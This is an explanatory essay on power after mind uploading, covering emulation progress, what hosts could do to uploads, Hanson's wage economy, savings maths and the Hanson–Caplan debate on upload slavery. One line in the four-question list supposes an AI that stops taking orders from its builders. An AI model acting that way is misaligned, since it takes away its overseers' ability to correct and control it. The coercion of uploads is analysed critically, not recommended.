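# Power After Uploading: Who Controls the Physical World and Whether Uploaded People Would Be Powerless

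## What uploaded people would depend on

Mind uploading is a proposed process of scanning a person's brain in enough detail to build a working computer model of it, and then running the model. A person whose mind runs on a computer in this way is called an uploaded person, or upload; some authors write "em" or "digital person". Nobody has yet uploaded a human. Writers who speculate about a society of uploads usually assume that uploads would be conscious and would keep the memories and character of the original people. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, but if uploads felt nothing, there would be nobody to mistreat, and the question of their power would lose most of its interest.

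An uploaded person could exist as software alone, without a body. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* contrasts this with the film *The Matrix*, whose heroes have physical bodies outside the simulated world. But the software would still run on chips in a building that somebody owns, powers and guards.

Suppose advanced AI made uploading cheap and most people chose it. They would live in simulated surroundings, while the physical resources (chips, buildings, energy, land, raw materials, robots and weapons) would stay with the resource holder, meaning whoever decides in practice how to use them. This could be a company, a state, an AI, or a biological person, meaning someone who still lives in their original body. The host, which operates the computers that uploads run on, might be the resource holder or only rent from it.

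### From a brain to a program

Copying how someone behaves is far easier than copying the person. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it only gives the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation if it gives them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. An upload has to be an emulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It would write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it was gone.

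Making an upload takes three kinds of work. Researchers record activity in living brains to learn how neurons respond to one another. They also map the structure of the particular brain they want to copy. To do this, they preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section under an electron microscope, and use software to trace every fibre from one section to the next while people correct its errors. This yields a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. Modellers then attach equations to the wiring and tune them until the model's activity matches the recordings. Nobody can record every neuron in a mammal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon, so the rules for inferring function from structure would have to come largely from worms, fish and flies.

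The mapping step destroys the brain. A non-destructive scan would have to capture the same detail from a living head, and no instrument comes close. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says that distinguishing single synapses, the contacts between neurons, requires a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. Functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres, nearly seven thousand times coarser in each direction. Two-photon microscopy reaches one micrometre, but only to a depth of about a millimetre. The memo doubts that even a superintelligent AI could get around this, because no known physical channel could carry petabytes of data out of living tissue without damaging it. It also acknowledges that its search for alternatives was not very thorough.

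Whether a scan is destructive matters for power as well as for medicine. After a destructive scan, the upload has no body outside to return to. A non-destructive scan would leave a biological original with a body and a bank account, who might defend the upload or might be willing to put it to work.

### How far brain emulation has got by late 2026

The largest complete brain map covers the whole brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the map, made with the Janelia research campus and other partners, in September 2026. For humans, the largest volume at synaptic resolution that Zanichelli and colleagues list is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. Simulating brains has progressed less than mapping them. In March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems said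 that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest result, in which the team joined a published brain model to a published virtual body, chose many of the links between them by hand, and left out nearly all learning. The brain model takes only the wiring and the number of contacts from the map. Every neuron in it has the same firing threshold because nobody can measure thresholds cell by cell, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explained in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026).

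Lifelike movement is weak evidence of a copied brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. Eon's head of engineering told the magazine that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The evidence for the mouse claims is even weaker. In December a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*, described a startup, Exin, whose AI agent spent three nights showing pictures and playing sounds to a live mouse and learning to predict its responses. The data come from one animal and have not been peer reviewed, and a model that predicts responses is a simulation in the sense above.

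Human emulation is therefore decades away at the present pace. Schons, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects it "likely in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives much the same estimate. Many people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, to come sooner. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and so predicts that AI will finish the research. AI could take over much of the remaining work. Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting one human sample, and at that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Capable AI would make that correction almost free, and would also design experiments and improve the models. Laboratory steps would still take time,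 because tissue needs weeks of chemical preparation and a cautious team would emulate a mouse first. The memo estimates about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. These figures are rough, and were worked out with heavy help from an AI model. If AGI does come first, however, the first uploads would wake in a world where AI already does much of the skilled work and somebody already controls the machines that do it.

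### What a running upload needs

Uploaded people would depend first on computing hardware, and early uploads would need a lot of it. The same memo estimates that one emulation running at the speed of a biological brain would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the H100 class, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. Memory determines the number, because the state of all the synapses takes up three to five petabytes and has to stay loaded. At 20,000 chips each, the forecast world stock of AI chips for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 people. Running eight billion people would take about four million times as many chips. A society of uploads would therefore require a very large fall in running cost, the yearly cost of keeping one upload going at a given speed. The first uploads, at least, would need hardware too large to carry around or keep at home.

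The chips running an upload would need cooling as well as electricity, because they turn nearly all the power they draw into heat. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them could draw 14 megawatts, not counting cooling, while the brain they replace uses about 20 watts. Chips, pumps and power supplies also wear out, so a person or robot has to replace them, and the spares come from factories that the upload probably doesn't run either.

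Network links let an upload talk to people on other machines, earn money, steer a robot and find out what is happening outside. Exit, an upload's ability to move to another host or to its own hardware without its present host's consent, also depends on these links because they are the only way to leave, and the present host can unplug them. Leaving would be slow at first, since sending four petabytes at 100 gigabits a second takes nearly four days, which is plenty of time for the host to notice.

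Uploaded people would also need physical protection from fire, flood, thieves and armies. They would need legal recognition too, because without it a judge would see only equipment and data belonging to the host.

An upload can sometimes survive losing one of these. If the power fails but a recent backup remains, the upload can resume later with a gap, which no biological person can do after a comparable failure. This depends on someone keeping the backup and someone deciding to restart the upload.

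### Six things a host could do

The host could pause an upload by halting the program and saving its state. The person would feel nothing, whether the pause lasted an hour or a century, and on waking would find that the date had jumped. If the host kept the file but never restarted the program, the result would be hard to tell apart from death, except that somebody could still reverse it.

A host that deletes the running program and every backup has killed the person. If an older backup survives, only the time since it was made is lost, and people disagree about whether that is death or severe amnesia.

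Slowing an upload down is less dramatic and easier to hide. A host could give an upload a hundredth of the usual computing time without causing any discomfort, but the outside world would seem to move a hundred times faster. Thirty days' notice of a change in terms would feel like about seven hours. The upload could hardly hold a job, follow a court case or organise with others, and its host could truthfully say that nobody had hurt it.

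Copying an uploaded person creates a second person with the same memories and attachments. The host could make the copy work, question it or sell it, and the original might never find out. Copying also weakens any bargaining power the original had, because the host can replace a worker who refuses a task with a copy saved before the worker thought of refusing.

Editing means changing an uploaded person or the world around them. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) lists being "editable" among the attractions of a good upload, and it would benefit people who control their own editing rights. Someone else with the same access could remove a grievance or install a loyalty, though such precise changes would require an understanding of the brain that nobody has. Rewinding a person would not require that understanding, because the host could just load last month's file. In a Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky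 imagines the operator of a virtual environment resetting it and all its inhabitants whenever a party the operator opposes comes to power.

A host could easily monitor everything an upload sees, hears and says, because it all passes through the host's machines. Decoding private thoughts from neural activity is much harder, but the host could instead copy the person, question the copy, delete it and try a different approach on a new copy until one answered. Uploads planning to resist would therefore have trouble keeping the plan secret.

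Whoever runs the computers that uploaded people live on could confine them, kill them and eavesdrop on them, as a prison warder can with prisoners. This host could also restore them to an earlier state, such as the day before they planned an escape, which no warder has ever been able to do. Encryption and tamper-proof hardware might take away some of the host's abilities, especially reading and editing minds, but they would not stop the host from turning off the power.

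### Three things people call power

This list alone doesn't show that uploads would be powerless, because power can mean at least three things. The first is wealth. An upload might own shares, land or a whole data centre, but ownership is a legal claim, which is worth something only while others honour it. The second is control over physical events, such as whether a machine keeps running, where a robot goes or who gets through a gate. The third is getting what one values, which may require neither wealth nor physical control.

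An uploaded person could have everything she wants and still depend entirely on her host's decisions. Suppose a retired violinist wants to be in good health and play quartets with three old friends in a hall with decent acoustics. As an upload, she has all of this, though she owns nothing and controls no machines. Her host runs the hall and her friends, who are also uploads. If the host decides to use the chips for something else, she loses all of it and can do nothing to prevent it.

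Her wants were also easy to meet because they were experience-directed, so a suitable simulated life could satisfy them in full. Suppose the cellist also wants his biological grandchildren to be safe. That is a world-directed value because it concerns what is true outside his own experience. A host can't satisfy it by showing him cheerful letters, but it can use them to deceive him, and he may have no way to check. Losing control over physical events leaves someone like him worse off even while the host is perfectly kind.

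Markets, treaties, laws and guardian AIs would each house uploads differently. Four questions bring out what each arrangement would mean for the people inside it:

1. Who controls the hardware? The holder of the title may be someone else entirely. What counts is who could cut the power tomorrow, and whether anybody could stop them.

2. What can uploads do if someone mistreats them? They might leave, refuse to work, go to court, call on allies outside or use machines of their own. Each of these fails if the host can block it.

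3. Whose values steer the remaining resources? Keeping uploads comfortable might one day take a small share of what Earth and space have to offer. Some people's values are easily satisfied, and a small share would do for them. Others have scale-hungry values, which every further unit of resources serves better, and they would care a great deal about who directs the rest.

4. What would change the answer? Hardware cheap enough for uploads to own and guard would, and so would a war between hosts, or an AI that stopped taking orders from the people who built it.

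## Hanson's upload economy: living on wages or on savings

An uploaded person who pays her running costs, whether from wages or savings, gives her host a reason to keep running her. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen to uploads who worked for a living, and he returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). In both, he assumes that uploading works and applies ordinary economic models of labour and capital to it.

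Both also assume that uploads arrive before human-level AI. In 1994 Hanson thought engineers might learn to copy a brain before they learned to write a program as capable as one, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding what it does. By 2016 he guessed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first uploads arrived. Uploads would then be the only machines that could do most human jobs, and employers would want a great many of them.

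### How wages fall to running cost

Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has already become an upload. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with nothing. The lawyer doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living. She decides it would be worth living if the copy's wages, plus interest on anything she gave it, covered some minimum standard of living.

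If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan out of its wages. Outside investors can lend the money, so the lawyer's own wealth doesn't limit how many copies she makes. Nor does the time needed to raise and train a worker, because a copy can start work on the day it first runs.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that lawyers earn $120,000 a year. A copy needs $20,000 a year for hardware, power and loan payments, and our lawyer wants it to have another $15,000 before she would consider its life worth living. She agrees to a new copy whenever the wage is above $35,000. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, so she keeps agreeing until it falls to $35,000. But a second uploaded lawyer, equally able, would be content with $2,000 beyond his costs. He keeps copying himself until the wage is $22,000, and his copies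 take the work. Hanson's argument requires only a few people like him, as long as there are too many for them to conspire to keep wages up. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but most of the old ones would be out of work and a large share of the new ones would be copies of the same man.

This would take time, because people learn most jobs by working alongside others, and early uploads would have poor bodies or none. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. Investors could lend a copy the money to learn a trade that no upload yet knew.

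In his 2016 book, Hanson estimated that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and engineers had found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. The blog Bayesian Investor asked whether "near subsistence" meant wages 1% or 50% above running cost, and thought Hanson was hinting at 50%. The difference affects how long an upload must work before it can live off its savings. At normal speed, with a 4% return and steady costs, that would take 28 years for an upload that saved half its running cost each year and about 118 years for one that saved 1%.

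Uploads on these wages would work perhaps twelve hours a day, but they would not go hungry or fall ill, and their virtual surroundings could be splendid. Hanson thinks most of them would be glad to exist. He may well be right, but selection would be the reason. As wages fell, only people who valued life even when it was hard would agree to more copies, and investors would look for candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values" because they would be the most likely to repay. Their contentment would therefore be poor evidence that an ordinary person would be content with the same life after uploading.

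Uploads could also run much faster than biological people. Hanson's 1994 example used a speedup of about 260 times. In the book, the typical upload is about a thousand times faster, and most uploads are copies that someone makes for one task and then ends. He expects the economy to double every few weeks and the era to last a year or two of calendar time.

### Who gains, and who loses their hardware

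People who own assets benefit most in this economy. Hanson counts a person's ability to earn wages as part of their wealth, alongside land, buildings and company shares. Copying uploads lowers the value of that ability but raises the value of most other assets, and he expects total wealth to rise. Someone who owned a bit of everything, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, would gain more in dividends than they lost in wages, so they could stop working and still get richer every year.

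Biological people are the usual example of people who would live on savings. Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that they would all have to retire but would be rich as a group. The economist Bryan Caplan, who agrees about wages, wrote on Econlib that humans would live well above subsistence because they would own land, capital and great numbers of robots. But uploads could own shares too, if the law allowed it. Hanson remarked in 1994 that a person with capital could upload, refuse to be copied, and become "effectively immortal". So the rich in his scenario are owners and the poor are wage earners, and uploads could be in either group.

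Uploads who copy themselves heavily end up poorer per copy. Hanson doesn't count this as a loss because they chose it, just as parents choose children over a richer life without them. The lawyer's copies remember agreeing, but they are no worse off only if their lives are as good as the one she expected when she agreed. Further copying keeps pushing wages down after that.

Near-subsistence wages also leave uploads no money to cover bad luck. Hanson describes a copy made for a risky venture. The copy will probably fail, run out of money and have to be "evicted" from its brain and body, at which point it stops running. If somebody keeps the file, it might start again one day, but an upload with no money can't pay for that. Hanson says some people would see this as death, while others would see it as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. He expects the second group to take over,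 since they would accept gambles that the first group refused.

Steady work would not give uploads much protection. Carl Shulman argued in a 2008 post, which MinibearRex (2012) summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations*, that slightly better new models would outcompete the old ones, who might then have a reason to fight back. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with age, so even the best worker would have to retire after a few centuries of experience.

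Hanson still argues that nearly everyone could end up better off. One condition is that people diversify their wealth before wages fall. Most people's main asset is their future pay, so he suggests letting them swap a fraction of it for shares in a mutual fund. He admits that many might not bother and then demand that politicians fix the mistake.

Investors would also gain only if lenders could collect. If copies could default freely, nobody would finance them, and none of their wages would reach investors. Lenders might protect themselves by refusing anyone whose copy had defaulted on purpose or by lending to a whole family of copies at once, but the law would have to allow either approach.

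If these measures failed, Hanson would rather have governments tax uploads and copies, and pay the proceeds to the people who lost out, than ban them. In a footnote he concedes that, if each copy is counted separately, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. A limit on copying would protect wages more directly, but he thinks it would need strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance, since one country that permitted copying could undercut the rest.

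The argument shows that the gains would be large enough to compensate everyone, but not that anyone would pay the compensation. A person who uploaded with no savings, in a country that paid no benefits, would be as poor as the lawyer's copies without having chosen to be.

### If AI already works for less

Hanson's premise that uploading would arrive before human-level AI was disputed from the start. He told Gizmodo that employers still paid far more to "rent" people than to rent machines, which showed how much work machines couldn't do. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) objected that Hanson had set aside surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within fifty years, and had relied instead on informal conversations in which experts said their own fields had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. Alexander added that Hanson seemed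 not to have asked any neuroscientists when brain emulation would arrive. As the previous section explained, human-level AI now looks likely to arrive before uploading and to do much of the work of inventing it.

Suppose an AI can draft a contract as well as our lawyer, and that running it for a year costs $2,000 (another invented figure). No client will pay her much more than that for the same work, while her running cost is still $20,000. She falls about $18,000 short every year, and neither working harder nor charging less would close the gap. Hanson's copying mechanism also stops, because no investor will finance a copy that can't cover its running cost, let alone repay a loan. In another footnote from 1994, Hanson gave "an A.I. contract lawyer" as an example of something that the hardware of the day might already be able to run, if slowly.

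*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) explains the economics for biological workers using a standard formula for output, Y = A·L^a·K^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to no more than one. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. Because a is less than one, adding labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows enough to make up for it. AI that can do any job counts as labour, and companies can add it as fast as they can make chips.

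Before AI, the cost of food set a floor on wages. If wages stayed below it, workers died, labour became scarce and wages recovered. Barnett argues that AI replaces this floor with a lower one, the cost of running an AI. He thinks AI will be cheaper per unit of work even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, because people get tired, lose concentration and forget things. A faithful upload would have the same weaknesses.

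One common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain if each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, even if one is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but denies that it helps, because it implies only that there will be some job for a human to do, not that the job will pay enough to live on.

A better reason for hope is that AI would also build factories and invent things, which raises K and A. For this reason, Barnett thinks wages could hold up or even rise for many years after AGI. He says he is guessing, but he puts the chance that wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred.

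Uploads would probably gain less from such a boom than biological workers. If AI labour stayed expensive for a while, the most likely cause would be a shortage of chips, which uploads also need. The shortage would raise an upload's rent along with its wage, so an upload that uses ten times as much computing as an AI to draft the same contract would lose money at any chip price. A biological lawyer's groceries would cost about the same as before, at least at first. The exceptions would be jobs where the customer wants a particular person, or somebody who was once human, and it's hard to say how many such jobs there would be.

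If AI does the same work for less, uploads would achieve little by refusing to work, because their hosts would lose nothing. In Hanson's scenario, the lawyers' labour produces everybody else's dividends, so their lenders and hosts have a reason to treat them tolerably.

If wages became worthless, people would have to live on savings or transfers. Barnett mentions dividends, welfare payments and charity as ways they could still live well. Mechanize's *Life after work* argues that full automation would make the world so much richer that even a small amount of capital would probably be enough for a comfortable retirement, but that people with almost none might starve. Mechanize's business is automating jobs, so it has an interest in the optimistic part of this argument. Hanson's tax on copies would raise little in this case because few people would be making copies. Governments would have to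 tax AI companies, land or whatever else had become valuable. Hanson's advice to savers in 1994 was to diversify or, failing that, to save more, whether uploads or AI came first.

### How much an upload would need to save

An upload with no useful labour to sell and no benefits needs an endowment, a sum of money that pays its running cost for ever. Call the running cost in the first year c, the yearly return on savings after inflation r, and the yearly growth in running cost g, also after inflation. If payment falls due at the end of each year, the sum needed is

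W = c / (r − g)

With c at $20,000 and r at 4%, and purely as an illustration, this gives:

| Yearly change in running cost (g) | Endowment needed (W) | What happens in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | about $143,000 | earns $5,700, pays $20,000, leaves about $129,000 |
| 0% | $500,000 | earns $20,000, pays $20,000, leaves $500,000 |
| 2% | $1,000,000 | earns $40,000, pays $20,000, leaves $1,020,000 |
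| 3% | $2,000,000 | earns $80,000, pays $20,000, leaves $2,060,000 |
| 4% or more | no finite sum is enough | |

The last column shows how the formula works. At 2% growth, next year's bill will be $20,400, so the fund must also grow by 2%, and the upload can spend only half of the return. At −10%, the upload spends some of its capital every year, but the bill shrinks at the same rate as the capital.

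Small errors in estimating g matter a lot because how long savings last depends on the gap between r and g. An upload that saved $1 million to live on forever, expecting 2% growth, would run out of money after about 72 years if growth were 3%. If g equals r, the same $1 million lasts 52 years, and a fund ten times as large lasts only ten times as long.

The cheapest case in the table assumes that running costs fall by 10% a year for ever, which they can't. At that rate, a cost of $20,000 would fall to 53 cents after a century. But most of the saving comes early. If costs fell by 10% a year for twenty years and then stayed flat, the endowment needed would be about $163,000. A person who uploaded while hardware was still improving quickly could therefore live on a far smaller endowment than someone who uploaded after the improvement had stopped.

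The very fast growth Hanson predicts would help savers by raising r, but less than one might expect, because c would rise too. A chip's owner could earn the same high return elsewhere, so they would charge a higher rent. Caplan doubts that growth would be so fast because he thinks zoning, regulation and scarce resources would slow it. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have said the same before farming or industry.

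### Running slower, and what could raise the bill

An upload that can't afford its running cost can run more slowly, an option no biological person has. Halving its speed roughly halves the computing it needs each calendar year. A year of subjective life still takes the same amount of computing, but it is spread over more calendar time, so the upload's savings earn more interest for each subjective year.

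In Alexander's example, running at normal speed costs $100 a year, and the upload has saved only $10. At a thousandth of normal speed it needs ten cents a year, which is what $10 earns at 1% interest. It can then retire forever, but it will experience only about one week every twenty years. In the formula, this is c/r with g at zero.

Memory limits how much an upload can save by slowing down, because it has to store its whole mind at any speed. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that slowing down stops being worthwhile once storage costs about as much as computing. Suppose memory made up $1,000 of our upload's $20,000 yearly cost. At a tenth of normal speed, the upload would cost $2,900 a year and need $72,500 in savings at zero growth. At a thousandth, it would cost $1,019 a year and need about $25,500, and slowing down further would save almost nothing.

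Nobody knows what share of the cost of running an upload would go to memory. From the relative prices of computing and memory, Hanson estimated that the slowest uploads worth running would run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. If so, memory is a tiny share of the cost, and almost any savings would be enough to live on. The chip estimate in the previous section suggests a much larger share for early uploads, because memory determined how many chips they needed. But a slow upload might be able to move most of its data to cheaper storage, because it would need each piece less often.

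An upload that chose to run this slowly would have as little time to react to outside events as one whose host had slowed it down. Hanson notes that such retirees would live only as long as the civilisation around them stayed stable, and Alexander expects a war to destroy the data centre within a couple of their subjective minutes.

As for g, the main threat is competition for the things an upload runs on. Barnett imagines AIs bidding up the price of land until a biological person can't afford food grown on it. Uploads would face this competition sooner because they need the same chips and electricity as AI companies. If an extra chip running an AI kept earning more, its owner would charge an upload just as much to use it, and anyone with a large fortune and values that call for ever more resources would push the price up further. Technical progress could mask the rise in prices for decades.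 But Barnett expects progress to slow as it nears physical limits, and land and energy would then become the main constraints. A host could also raise its prices because its tenants couldn't leave.

An upload could partly protect itself by owning some of what it uses. If it owned its chips, it would pay only for power, space, repairs and replacements. If it owned shares in chip factories, power stations and land, its dividends would tend to rise along with its bills. This is a better reason to diversify, as Hanson advises, than the one he gave. The protection lasts only as long as companies keep paying owners whose labour nobody needs and courts keep enforcing those owners' rights.

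## Owners who enslave uploads, and uploads who overthrow owners

In the summer of 2016, Hanson and Bryan Caplan, both economists at George Mason University, argued on their blogs about whether uploads would be slaves. Hanson's uploaded lawyer can refuse to be copied, and her copies keep whatever they earn beyond their costs. Caplan thinks nobody would ask her permission. Other writers have started from the same facts, that software minds would be easy to copy and could run very fast, and concluded that uploads would overthrow whoever owned their hardware.

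### Caplan's case for expecting slavery

Caplan expects most uploads to be slaves in effect, "with little human personality". His argument has five steps:

1. Most people would not see uploads as human, so their laws wouldn't either. Caplan thinks empathy evolved to help humans cooperate with other humans, and that people feel only a little of it for anything else.
2. Biological people would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. If neither morals nor law stopped them, they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of the options.
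3. An employer has only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is that he doesn't know exactly what they can do. It counts for even less if he can pick docile people to start with.
4. Copying would remove his ignorance. He could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, record what they achieved, and threaten every later copy with terrible pain if it did worse.
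5. Nothing would loosen his control later. Kinder treatment would cost more and more as the upload economy grew, and people selected for docility would be unlikely to organise a revolt.

Caplan is cheerful about these five steps because he doubts that uploads would be conscious and expects biological people to become very rich. Anyone who thinks uploads could suffer will see them as a warning.

In his reply to Hanson, Caplan explained why it matters so much for slave owners to know exactly how much each slave can do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves in ten. Owners who set high quotas but couldn't tell laziness from inability therefore punished many people to no purpose. But copies of one person all start with the same ability. If a test shows that our lawyer can draft six contracts a day when terrified, her owner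 can demand six from every copy and will rarely have to carry out the threat.

This works best where the owner can count the output and judge its quality. He could easily miss a flaw in a contract that only emerges in court five years later. Fear may also stop workers from saying useful things. A reader of Econlib described employing a man on work release from prison, who couldn't risk disagreeing with him because any complaint might send the man back to his cell. The man was more productive when he later returned as a free employee. That is one boss's recollection, but an owner could lose money if none of his lawyers dared to tell him that a deal was illegal.

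Hanson argued that threats of pain seem to motivate only the most routine physical work. He said the best comparison for uploads would be the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody tortures them to get more work out of them. Caplan answered that the research on motivation had studied people who were free to quit. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, feared execution, and built a bomb quickly. Hanson said that slaves under Stalin and Hitler had generally produced little, and Caplan replied that the labour camps existed mainly to crush enemies. The bomb is still weak evidence that terror works, because Soviet spies had supplied details of the American design, so fear alone doesn't explain the speed.

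Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about docility. Hanson expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, and Caplan asked on Econlib why they wouldn't pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", and Caplan regards brain emulation as a faster way to get the same result. Hanson found no data on docility among slaves, but he did find that psychologists group docility with passivity, which is linked more closely to neuroticism than to any other major trait. Neurotic people tend to be less productive. But these correlations describe ordinary populations, and an owner who can copy people needs to find only one person among billions who is docile, talented and emotionally stable.

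### Volunteers who can't go back

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either have to expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He imagines them as highly paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, living in a world that forbids slavery. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of uploading, adds that people who expected to become slaves would refuse to upload, except perhaps to escape death, and would campaign for upload rights while still alive.

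This is a good reason to think that uploading would begin with promises, but a much weaker reason to think that hosts would keep them, since a volunteer who discovers that the terms have changed has no body to go back to. Dying people would also accept worse terms than healthy people would. Hanson himself expects scans of "the most promising young children" to follow soon after the first volunteers, although a young child can't meaningfully agree to be scanned.

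Uploads could also be stolen. In his book, Hanson says that most would fear "mind-theft" as a route to torture and slavery. A volunteer's contract with a host would not bind a thief who copied the file. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy. Slavery could therefore become common even if nearly every upload started life on good terms.

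### Whether slavery would pay

Hanson claims more broadly that slavery would usually be a bad way to get work out of uploads. In *The Future of Slavery*, he reviews the economics of slavery and treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights that an owner can combine in different ways.

| Arrangement | What the worker controls | Where owners used it |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Almost nothing, and the owner often threatens pain | Galleys, silver mines, cotton fields |
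| Mixed control | Many details of the work and some of the income | Domestic service and complex jobs |
| Debt | Choice of job and home, in return for a fixed payment or a share of income | Often in the cities of the American South |
| Ransom | The rights that the worker or the worker's associates buy back, often on credit | Where someone else could motivate the worker better |

Full control of slaves suited simple work that an overseer could watch. Owners tended to leave slaves some freedom and income when a job required judgement or gave them chances to escape or sabotage the work. Hanson expects most uploads to have complex jobs and concludes that debt would be "good enough" for employers. People sometimes sold themselves into slavery in hard times, but he thinks poor uploads could run more slowly instead. He admits that full control might be efficient for some jobs, and that uploads would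 be easier to watch and keep from escaping than biological people.

The historian Bradley Hansen, in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), disputed several of the facts in Robin Hanson's review. Hanson had written that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen pointed out that the share in southern states ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also suggested that credit market failures might explain why southern owners didn't turn slaves into debtors, though he thought plantation productivity was a more likely reason. Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. This weakens Hanson's hope that better credit would discourage slavery among uploads, because lenders can finance owners as readily as workers who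 want to buy their freedom.

Hanson had treated indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery, and Hansen knew of no historian who would do so. Hanson also estimated that white men fathered 1 to 2% of the children born to enslaved women, and called the subject overrated. Hansen replied that nobody knows the share, and that when the interviewers were African American, as many as 10% of former slaves said they had a white father. Owners committed this abuse for their own gratification, so arguing that cruelty lowers output would do little to prevent it.

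Past slave societies also had trouble replacing their slaves. Hanson found that most slaves were captives from wars and that their numbers usually dwindled between wars. This was probably because interest rates were too high for owners to profit from raising children. The American South was an exception. Copying uploads would remove this limit, since an owner could create another trained adult in the time it takes to load a file.

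Low wages might be a better reason than history to expect uploads to stay free. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that when a worker earns barely more than it costs to keep her alive, an owner has almost nothing to take. In the invented example from the last section, the cheaper lawyer's copies each earn $22,000 a year and cost $20,000 to run, so an owner who took all their earnings would gain $2,000 per copy, before paying for monitoring. If forced labour made the copies 10% less productive, he would lose $2,200 of output per copy and would do better to hire free uploads. If fear made them 10% more productive, as Caplan might expect, he would gain $4,200 per copy, and owners like him could price free uploads out of the profession.

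Before wages fall, however, the same owner could take $100,000 a year from each copy, because lawyers would still earn $120,000. People would therefore be most tempted to enslave uploads at the beginning, when there were few of them and courts had barely considered their legal status.

### Copies that would die for one another

A workforce of uploads might accept deletion without being threatened. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes "superorganisms", groups of related uploads who would willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

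The economic advantage comes from saving an upload at her best. Suppose the host saves the lawyer's state when she is rested and alert. Whenever a short job arrives, the host starts a copy from that state, lets it finish and deletes it. No copy gets tired or bored or has to sleep. For a longer job, the host can save a new state once a copy has read the background papers. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A group could also try out a teaching method on thousands of copies, keep the best student and delete the others.

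An upload who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape from this arrangement. One who believed that she survived as long as a near-identical copy did might not mind it. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers asked accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she would die. Other uploads might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. If wages fell close to the cost of running an upload, even a modest advantage would let uploads who accepted deletion outbid the rest for hardware, and they could soon make up most of the population.

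The copies Shulman describes could also trust one another unusually well. A group could test a saved person in staged situations, inspect her software, and then run as many copies of her as it liked. It would replace each copy before experience changed its loyalties. One reliable person could then staff an army, a civil service, and a police force with an officer for each of the other residents.

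He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. A country of ordinary individuals would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat it as routine deletion because it would soon rebuild its numbers on captured hardware.

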